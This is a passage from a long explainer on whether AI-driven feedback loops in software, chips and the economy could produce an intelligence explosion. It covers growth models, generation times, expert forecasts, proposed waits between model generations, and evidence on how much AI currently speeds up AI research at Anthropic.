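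Whether broad capability accelerates depends on how much it gains from each improvement in algorithms. Suppose the total elasticity for algorithms is 1.2, above the threshold of 1. If every 1% gain in efficiency makes further gains 0.3% less useful for broad tasks, the corresponding figure for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Algorithms then improve faster and faster, while progress in broad capability slows down.

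This limit wouldn't stop the loop if narrow skills are enough for AI research, but they might not be. It can take months or years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, so that judgment is about as hard to check as the work in many jobs outside computing. If AI improved only at work that can be checked quickly, the rest of research would become the slow step, and the narrow acceleration would end too.

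Forethought thinks progress on narrow tasks would spread to other kinds of work. The AlphaZero learning algorithm mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained to play chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. An AI company could therefore develop a better learning algorithm on tasks it can check, then use it to learn other kinds of work from real examples. Forethought estimates that a thousand people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience of a job. That is a small amount of data by current standards, so the plan depends on AI first finding an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples than today's models need.

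## Loops that run through chips and the wider economy

A shortage of chips would be less of an obstacle if AI could help supply more of them. AI can help engineers design better chips, and with robots it could eventually help build the factories that make chips and the power stations that run them. It also earns money, which AI companies can spend on more computing power. These loops are slower than the one through software, because a new chip can't be used for research until it has been made and installed in a data centre.

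### Three kinds of explosion

In a *software-only* explosion, the supply of chips stays fixed and progress speeds up through better algorithms and data. In a *chip-technology* explosion, AI also does the research that improves chips, but factories keep making about as many chips as before. In a *full industrial* explosion, AI and robots also expand production, including the production of robots.

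| Explosion | One trip around the loop | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software-only | Days to months, for experiments and training runs | The least computation a given ability requires, which nobody knows |
| Chip-technology | Months to years, for design, manufacturing and installation | The least energy and space a computation requires |
| Full industrial | Years at first, while people still do much of the building | Energy, raw materials and waste heat |

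Chip technology and chip production have recently contributed about equally to growth in computing power. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips companies used grew 1.6-fold a year and the performance of each chip also grew 1.6-fold. If companies had kept the number of chips fixed and replaced them all every year, performance would have grown only 1.6-fold a year.

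Chip research looks promising for a feedback loop. The data from Bloom and his co-authors imply a β of roughly 0.2 for chips, which makes *r* about 5 if λ is 1. If AI did all the research and ran on the chips it improved, the loop would be far above the threshold. But if each generation of chips took two years to design, make and install, even this loop would complete only three cycles in six years. Ideas for chips may also become harder to find at a faster rate as transistors approach the size of a few atoms.

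### When two loops speed each other up

Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on each chip, and some of them can work on chip design. Better chips in turn let the company run more AI researchers, some of whom can work on software. The software and chip loops can therefore accelerate together even if each is too weak to accelerate on its own.

Suppose gains in software and hardware have these effects:

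| A 1% gain in | Software improvements arrive faster by | Hardware improvements arrive faster by |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Hardware | 0.5% | 0.5% |

On its own, each would fade, because 0.6 and 0.5 are both below one. But if software improves by 1% and hardware by about 0.9%, software improvements then arrive about 0.6 + 0.45 = 1.05% faster, and hardware improvements about 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95% faster. Each increase is about 1.05 times the initial gain in the same technology, so both growth rates rise.

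Mathematicians call this multiple the *dominant eigenvalue* of the table. It is the equivalent, for several linked sectors, of total elasticity for a single sector. Acceleration sustains itself when the eigenvalue is above 1. If software and hardware helped each other by 0.4 instead of 0.5, the eigenvalue would be 0.95 and acceleration in both would fade.

An eigenvalue just above one produces very slow acceleration. If software started out doubling in efficiency every year and hardware every 13 months, both would be growing only about 50% faster after ten years. The equations would reach a singularity after about 29 years.

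### Davidson and colleagues' model

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues extend this reasoning to a network of research sectors. As in Jones's equation, ideas get harder to find, but research and automation in one sector also make research in other sectors more productive.

Automation strengthens two kinds of feedback in this network. In the *technological loop*, progress in one research sector speeds up progress in the others, as with software and hardware above. In the *economic loop*, better technology raises output, and people invest some of the extra output in computing power and further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In money terms, this means each dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar in output, according to Davidson, Halperin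 and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

Checking the condition requires data on labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Davidson and colleagues took their estimates of diminishing returns from Bloom and his co-authors and from a 2024 study of language models. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the long-run growth rate doubles when that share reaches 8%, and growth becomes explosive at 13%.

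A simple calculation shows how growth can respond so sharply. If each extra dollar of output led to another 50 cents, which led to another 25 cents and so on, the total would be two dollars. If each dollar led to another 90 cents, the total would be ten dollars. If each dollar led to another full dollar, the total would have no limit.

Whether growth becomes explosive also depends heavily on which tasks AI automates. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. In the simulation that has drawn the most attention, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. The simulation uses recent trends in AI progress but leaves out bottlenecks.

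The 13% threshold is so low partly because this version of the model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks to one, so the tasks that only people can do never cap output. Those tasks would limit output much more at the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. Davidson and colleagues agree that these bottlenecks matter, but they find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. The question then becomes how fast AI learns the remaining tasks rather than how many it already does, and that speed is harder to estimate from today's data.

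Recent US history also gives some reason not to take the 13% too literally. If the elasticity of substitution is one, automating about 13% of workers' tasks would lower labour's share of income by about as much as it has fallen in US private business since 2000. Yet growth did not take off over that period. The comparison is loose, because profits also affect labour's share, much of the automation was probably outside research, and ordinary machines improve more slowly than AI. But it suggests that 13% can't be a threshold for every kind of automation.

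### How revenue buys computing power

The economic loop can also work inside one company. If a better model brings in more revenue, the company can buy more chips and data to make an even better model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens, and note that it could speed up AI progress without much effect on the wider economy.

They apply Davidson and colleagues' eigenvalue condition to a model with one kind of algorithm and several kinds of computing power. Acceleration sustains itself when the sum of three terms exceeds one:

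- core loop: ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) / (1 − ε(*Ȧ*, *A*))
- training compute and data: ε(*Y*, *C*) × (ε(*C*, *T*) + ε(*C*, *D*))
- experiment and inference compute: ε(*Y*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) × (ε(*Ȧ*, *E*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *K*)) / (1 − ε(*Ȧ*, *A*))

Here *Y* is the company's revenue or a country's output, *D* is data, and *K* is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. The other letters mean the same as before.

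The invented example that introduced loop strength, in which algorithmic progress had a total elasticity of only 0.7, shows the effect most clearly. Suppose also that raising both training compute and data by 1% makes AI 0.6% more capable, and that raising both experiment and inference compute by 1% speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.5%. The outcome then depends on how much revenue rises when AI becomes 1% more capable.

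| Term | Revenue rises 0.3% | Revenue rises 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Core loop | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Training compute and data | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Experiment and inference compute | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Total | 0.92 | 1.16 |

With the larger response, spending on computing power makes the loop accelerate when it would otherwise fade. The second term involves no new algorithms, so in principle a company could keep accelerating just by earning more money and buying more computing power.

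In this calculation, 1% more revenue always buys 1% more new computing power. That assumption is reasonable for one company, which can outbid others without changing the price of chips much. If the whole industry tries to buy more while chip factories are full, companies will mostly drive up the price.

Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power doesn't go to frontier AI, so leading AI companies still have room to expand by taking capacity from other buyers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending growth at about fourfold a year. Total capacity is growing more slowly, so one company's recent growth is a poor guide to the growth the whole industry could sustain.

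### How fast capacity is growing

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the wider loops were already strong enough to speed themselves up, the growth rate should be rising. The slowdown is only weak evidence that they aren't, because 2023 included the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

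Capacity for running AI agents is growing faster than ordinary computing capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that ordinary capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same period. This may matter more for the supply of AI agents that do research than for experiments, which depend heavily on training.

### Limits on building

A leading chip factory usually takes two to four years to build and equip, so a six-year intelligence explosion would leave time for only two or three rounds of new factories, each using what companies had learned from the last. AI chips also need specialised memory and packaging, which only a few companies can supply. More AI engineers might shorten construction, but builders would still have to wait for concrete to set and for suppliers to make and deliver the machines.

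Data centres have been less of an obstacle than one might expect. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But a data centre can be built quickly if the chips and electricity for it already exist, so this trend doesn't show that the supply of either can grow as fast.

Electricity is a larger obstacle. AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares with the consumption of New York state. At 30 gigawatts, AI would use a little under 1% of the world's electricity. If that use doubled every year, it would equal the world's current consumption in about seven years. More efficient chips would postpone the problem, but new power stations and transmission lines often take many years to plan and build.

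Money could run short even sooner. The hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every 13 months, according to Epoch AI, and the world's capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. If that spending also doubled every 13 months, it would exceed the current annual output of the United States, about $30 trillion, in a little over five years. Epoch AI also projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. The companies can borrow to cover the gap for a while, but eventually either AI has to make the economy much larger or spending has to grow more slowly.

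Political opposition could also delay construction. People who live near planned data centres often object to the noise, the water use and the effect on electricity bills, and some local governments have blocked projects. Companies can build elsewhere, but a full industrial explosion would need far more sites, which would give more people reason to object. Governments could instead speed up construction by making land available and approving permits quickly if they thought a rival country was getting ahead.

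Slow adoption would weaken the economic loop, because AI can't bring in the money for more chips until customers find uses for it. Businesses took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers. So far, though, demand for AI has exceeded supply. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that nearly $700 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies would not be enough to meet full demand.

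This demand could weaken if the customers who can easily use AI already do and the rest have to change how they work first. AI companies and chip designers are less likely to delay, since they already know how to use AI and gain directly from faster research. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore a better reason to doubt a full industrial explosion than to doubt a faster loop between software and chip design.

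## How fast and how far an explosion could go

Whether AI progress will accelerate, whether it will reach a singularity and how far it will get are three different questions. Progress can accelerate without getting very far. In the example of software and chips that speed each other up, both were growing only about 50% faster after ten years. Progress can also get a long way while slowing down from the first day, if automation gives it a fast enough start. A singularity is a property of an equation, which may fit real progress well for years before it stops fitting.

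### Acceleration without a singularity

In models built on Jones's equation, the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* raised to some power. If that power is above one, progress accelerates and always reaches a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that acceleration and singularity go together in these models only because of the kind of equation economists chose.

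Let *f*(*A*) be the speed of improvement at each level of *A*, and suppose it is always positive. A small gain d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level, *A*₀, gives the time needed to reach infinity:

*t*\* = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, *A* has a singularity at time *t*\*. When *f*(*A*) is *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the integral is 1, so *A* reaches infinity after one unit of time. When *f*(*A*) is *A*, the integral is infinite and *A* grows exponentially.

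The function *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A* lies between these cases. The growth rate is now log *A*, which rises without limit, so progress is eventually faster than any exponential. But the integral is still infinite, so there is no singularity, and *A* is finite on every date. Suppose *A* starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every year. *A* is then 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10¹⁶ after four. The total elasticity is always above one but falls towards one as *A* grows, from about 1.43 when *A* is 10 to 1.03 when *A* is 10¹⁶.

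Growth like this could occur if the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to *A* and each became slightly more productive as their number grew, because they learned from one another. Ord thinks this would take some luck, since duplicated effort or harder problems could easily slow growth below this rate.

Measurements alone cannot settle whether the integral is finite, because that depends on *f*(*A*) all the way to infinity and data cover only a short range. If AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would be accelerating. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, there would never be a singularity. A measured elasticity above one is therefore evidence that progress is accelerating now, but much weaker evidence that a singularity will follow.

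### Generation time

These equations also assume that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In practice, developers have to design a model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore models progress as a series of steps, each lasting one generation time.

If *f*(*A*) is *A*², *A* starts at 1, and the unit of time is six months, the continuous equation reaches infinity after six months. If the same gain instead arrives once per six-month generation, *A* goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after two and a half years. However quickly the gains grow, they can't produce a singularity in this case, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

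Now suppose that the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many generations then fit into twelve months. The gains no longer have to grow to produce a singularity. Adding 1 to *A* each time is enough, and so are gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because their sum has no limit. Gains that halve each time are not enough, because their sum does have a limit. In the example of machines whose scores approach 200, a company could get through infinitely many generations in a year and still never reach 200.

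The generations also have to shorten quickly enough, as the table shows for a company whose first generation takes six months.

| Length of each generation | Length of the 20th | Time for the first 20 | Singularity possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six months | 6 months | 10 years | No |
| Six months divided by its number (6, 3, 2, 1.5 …) | 9 days | 22 months | No |
| Half the last, but never under a month | 1 month | 27.5 months | No |
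| Half the last, without limit | 30 seconds | 12 months | Yes |

In the second row, the time per generation shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the total time still has no limit. In the last row, a new generation of AI has to arrive every 30 seconds by the twentieth step, and even faster after that. On this analysis, a strong feedback loop normally produces acceleration without a singularity.

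AI companies make many improvements at once and put each into use when it is ready, rather than working in neat generations. Ord also considers this kind of smooth progress, using equations in which today's speed of improvement depends on the level of *A* some time ago. If that delay is fixed, these equations have no singularity either. GovAI cites this work in its discussion of slow training runs and doesn't dispute it.

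### What sets the shortest generation

Faster computers are the oldest suggestion for shortening a generation. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the machines they improve. If computing speed doubles after two years, the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. Continued forever, the series would fit infinitely many doublings into four years. This requires every doubling to take the same amount of work, but chip research has needed more and more work per doubling.

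Shorter training runs and improvements to existing models can also reduce the time between generations, but neither is likely to bring it near zero. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the loops that could matter take decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, months for a better way of training a model from scratch, and seconds for a better *scaffold* (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions).

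The fastest self-improvement loops also change the least about the system. An agent could redesign its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if the model inside stayed the same. The shortest practical length of a generation therefore depends on the slowest step that large improvements require, which at present is probably the main training run.

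A lower limit on generation time rules out a singularity, but progress could still be fast. Suppose every generation doubles capability. If each generation takes six months, capability grows fourfold a year, but if each takes one month, it grows 4,096-fold. Ord finds it plausible that progress would start as steady exponential growth at human speed, accelerate while generations shorten, settle into a much steeper exponential at machine speed, and level off as AI approaches some limit. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

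Since so much depends on generation time, Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report it, especially for initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows. This time would be easier to measure than the returns to research, because a company knows when a training run began and when staff started using the model.

### How much progress fits before the limits

An explosion could end well short of the greatest possible intelligence. The best possible neural network might be much less capable than some other kind of AI, and the best silicon chip less efficient than some other kind of computer. Training data might lack the information that some skills require. Progress could also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

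Davidson and Houlden estimated the distance to such limits as part of their 2025 simulations. They ran the loop for their imaginary company, with full automation and a fixed supply of chips, many times with different values for three main inputs:

- the initial speed-up, which makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in recent years
- the returns to research, *r*, across their estimated range of 0.4 to 3.6
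- the room left for improvement, between a millionfold and a 10¹⁶-fold gain in efficiency

They concluded that there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. A "year of progress" means the combined gains from chips and software in a recent year, although the hypothetical company can improve only its software.

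A simple calculation shows why the two probabilities differ so much. If a year of recent progress is roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency, three years' worth is about 10 doublings and ten years' worth is about 33. If efficiency was doubling every six months before automation, an initial eightfold speed-up shortens the first doubling to about 23 days. If λ is 1 and nothing else slows progress, the length of each later doubling depends on *r*.

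| *r* | Three years' worth of progress | Ten years' worth of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 months | 9 years |
| 1 | 7.5 months | 25 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 7 months |

With an *r* of 0.9, progress slows from the start, but the company still makes three years' worth of progress in less than one. Whether the loop sustains itself matters much more for ten years' worth, which at this *r* takes almost as long as it would at the ordinary pace. Ten years' worth also requires a ten-billionfold gain, so it is impossible in any run that sets the limit at a millionfold.

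The calculation has no minimum generation time, so the bottom row overstates the speed of progress. The 33rd doubling there takes about 14 hours, which is hardly long enough to train and test a new model. If each generation brings at most one doubling and takes at least a week, ten years' worth of progress takes about 10 months rather than 7. If each takes at least a month, the same progress takes 33 months. A minimum of a few weeks would therefore remove the singularity, and its exact length could determine whether an explosion takes one year or three, unless the company could make each generation much more than twice as good as the last.

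The limits are the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden used the human brain as a reference point for efficient learning, then asked various people how much further software could improve and had others review the answers. Davidson has since agreed that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely. The 60% is best read as a considered guess about what would follow full automation. It includes no date and doesn't estimate the chance that full automation happens.

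How far AI seems to have gone also depends on the measure. If we judge an AI system by the average time between its mistakes, that time rises to infinity as its accuracy approaches 100%, even though the system has only become reliable at one kind of task. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. It could become infinite while AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn quickly from a few examples. By contrast, taking the logarithm of a measure can make exponential growth look like a straight line, but it can't create or remove a singularity.

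### Forecasts with dates

METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was about *effective compute*, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. The difference in effective compute between two models is how many times more computing power a developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms.

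The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would be at least three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought a rapid acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a model's initial training and was unlikely to come from chips.

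They then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. A good score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have settled much less, because many forecasters already expected one by 2027.

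The groups remained far apart on what acceleration would do to the world. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap persisted when they assumed a threefold acceleration. Experts mostly took such an acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit its effects.

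With only eight experts, one or two different answers could noticeably shift a median. Five of them had an advanced degree in a relevant field or research experience in machine learning. The deadline also matters, because an explosion that began in late 2028 would come too late to count.

More recent forecasts cover the automation of AI research, which comes earlier in the process. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%, up from about 15%, but describes these guesses as unstable. The increase followed rapid progress on large programming tasks whose results are easy to check, which is weaker evidence about AI's ability to choose research directions. GovAI extrapolates the recent trend in METR's time horizon and projects that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete tasks that take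 an expert several months, though it calls such extrapolations tentative.

Forecasts in this field go out of date quickly. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that her January 2026 predictions about software engineering felt much too conservative a month later. The 2025 survey is therefore more useful for showing what would change forecasters' minds than for its probabilities.

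### Making generations longer on purpose

A company can also choose to lengthen its generations. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in AI capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with proposals for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the limit, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait.

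A fixed wait matters more as generations get shorter. Fourteen days adds about 8% to a six-month generation but doubles a two-week one. If generations start at six months and keep halving, the first ten take about 12 months without the wait and 16.6 months with it. The wait also rules out a singularity, because no generation can take less than 14 days. But the company can still use its older models during the wait, so research slows down rather than stops.

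The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects. As Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports, its median estimates are:

| Wait before each new model can help with capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
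| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The second milestone probably moves further because more generations come before it. Lifland stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain. Those for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The assumption about coverage is generous because Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models. A wait at one company also lengthens only that company's loop, so competitors can continue at full speed unless they adopt the same rule.

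Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He calls six weeks "very substantial" given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

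The AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of only 2 to 3 days in the wider race to dangerous capabilities, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Delaying a run by six weeks can set the race back by only days because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so the later run can start with better methods. The delay also happens only once, whereas a 14-day wait would apply to every new model.

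## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

Published figures for AI's effect on the speed of technical work range from a 19% slowdown to a 13-fold gain. AI improved a lot between those two reports, but they also measure different things.

### Tasks, researchers and the pace of progress

AI can speed up a single task, a researcher's whole output (the uplift) or model improvement. The effect usually shrinks at each step. Suppose a researcher spends half of a five-day week writing code, and AI makes that half ten times faster. The week's work now takes 2.75 days, so the uplift is about 1.8. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the company's compute stays the same, research effort rises by a factor of about 1.35, the square root of 1.8. If better algorithms account for half of the improvement in models and growth in training compute for the other half, models improve only about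 17% faster.

Time savings can also overstate how much AI speeds up a single researcher, because people give AI many jobs that they would never have done by hand. If an agent does ten hours' work in one hour, it saves nine hours only if someone would otherwise have done that work.

### Trials and surveys

The oldest and best-controlled evidence comes from a 2025 METR experiment with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, most of them small enough to finish in an hour or two. For each task, they estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (Willison, 2025), although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

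The slowdown is weak evidence about AI research today, because the developers knew their own code very well and most had little experience with such tools, which have since improved enormously. The gap between the developers' beliefs and the actual result is more worrying, because many later figures depend on people's own estimates.

METR tried to repeat the experiment, but by then many developers didn't want to work without AI. One compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation of why the new data are unreliable. Besides the refusals, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't accurately time developers who ran several agents at once. The new data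 showed an average speed-up of about 6%, which is probably too low because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to be missing from the experiment.

METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These estimates cover only tasks that staff chose to give to Claude Code, so the overall speedup could be much smaller. In a later METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI multiplied their own productivity by 1.4 to 2.

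### What Anthropic's figures imply

Anthropic's staff report larger gains. The forum user wunan quotes a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users from one of the company's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models). The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, gave about 4. By November, staff were informally reporting about 12, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

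The rise is probably real, but the levels are doubtful. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

The amount of code engineers merge can be measured without relying on anyone's impressions. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

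Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure would imply if the new code were as useful per line as the old. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is one, uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.83. The result hardly changes for other elasticities:

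| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers who code faster spend more of their time on everything else, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up would produce the same increase. These differences almost cancel out.

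The argument depends much more on the assumption about how much the extra code is worth. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. In that case, eight times as much code would have only about 2.7 times the value, and the uplift would be 1.6. Some of the extra code also goes into products such as Claude Code rather than research. Kwa allows for some of this and settles on an uplift of about 2.5.

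Even an uplift of 2.83 would not double the pace of research. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. By that rule, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast (2.83 to the power 0.55), and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic's statement in April that AI was still well short of doubling the pace of its progress therefore does not contradict Kwa.

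### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By November METR had more direct evidence. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

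METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one capability score. It compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
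| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The choice of developers matters a great deal, since including all of them lowers the estimated rise in pace from 90% to 40%.

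The estimate also depends on whether internal models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise as fast as before. The internal models released or disclosed since then fit a lasting acceleration better. Many people had expected a smaller speed-up, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

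Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI supplied 80% of the rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. The 80% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and outsiders cannot check the reasons for it.

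Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it says that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement if they accept its finding of no clear bottlenecks.

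METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

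Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called more than two plausible. METR used figures in that report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

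The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold. An estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the company is above or below 2.

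Benchmarks also leave out much of research. METR says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Two weeks after the assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from METR's tests of public models. One task was to design a new evaluation for METR's researchers, but METR staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though they kept improving rapidly on tasks that a computer can check.

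Other evidence on judgement is more favourable. In a comparison by Favaro and Clark, Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Making a good decision within a project is probably easier than designing a useful evaluation from scratch.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra divides progress into parts that AI speeds up and parts that it doesn't, and argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold.

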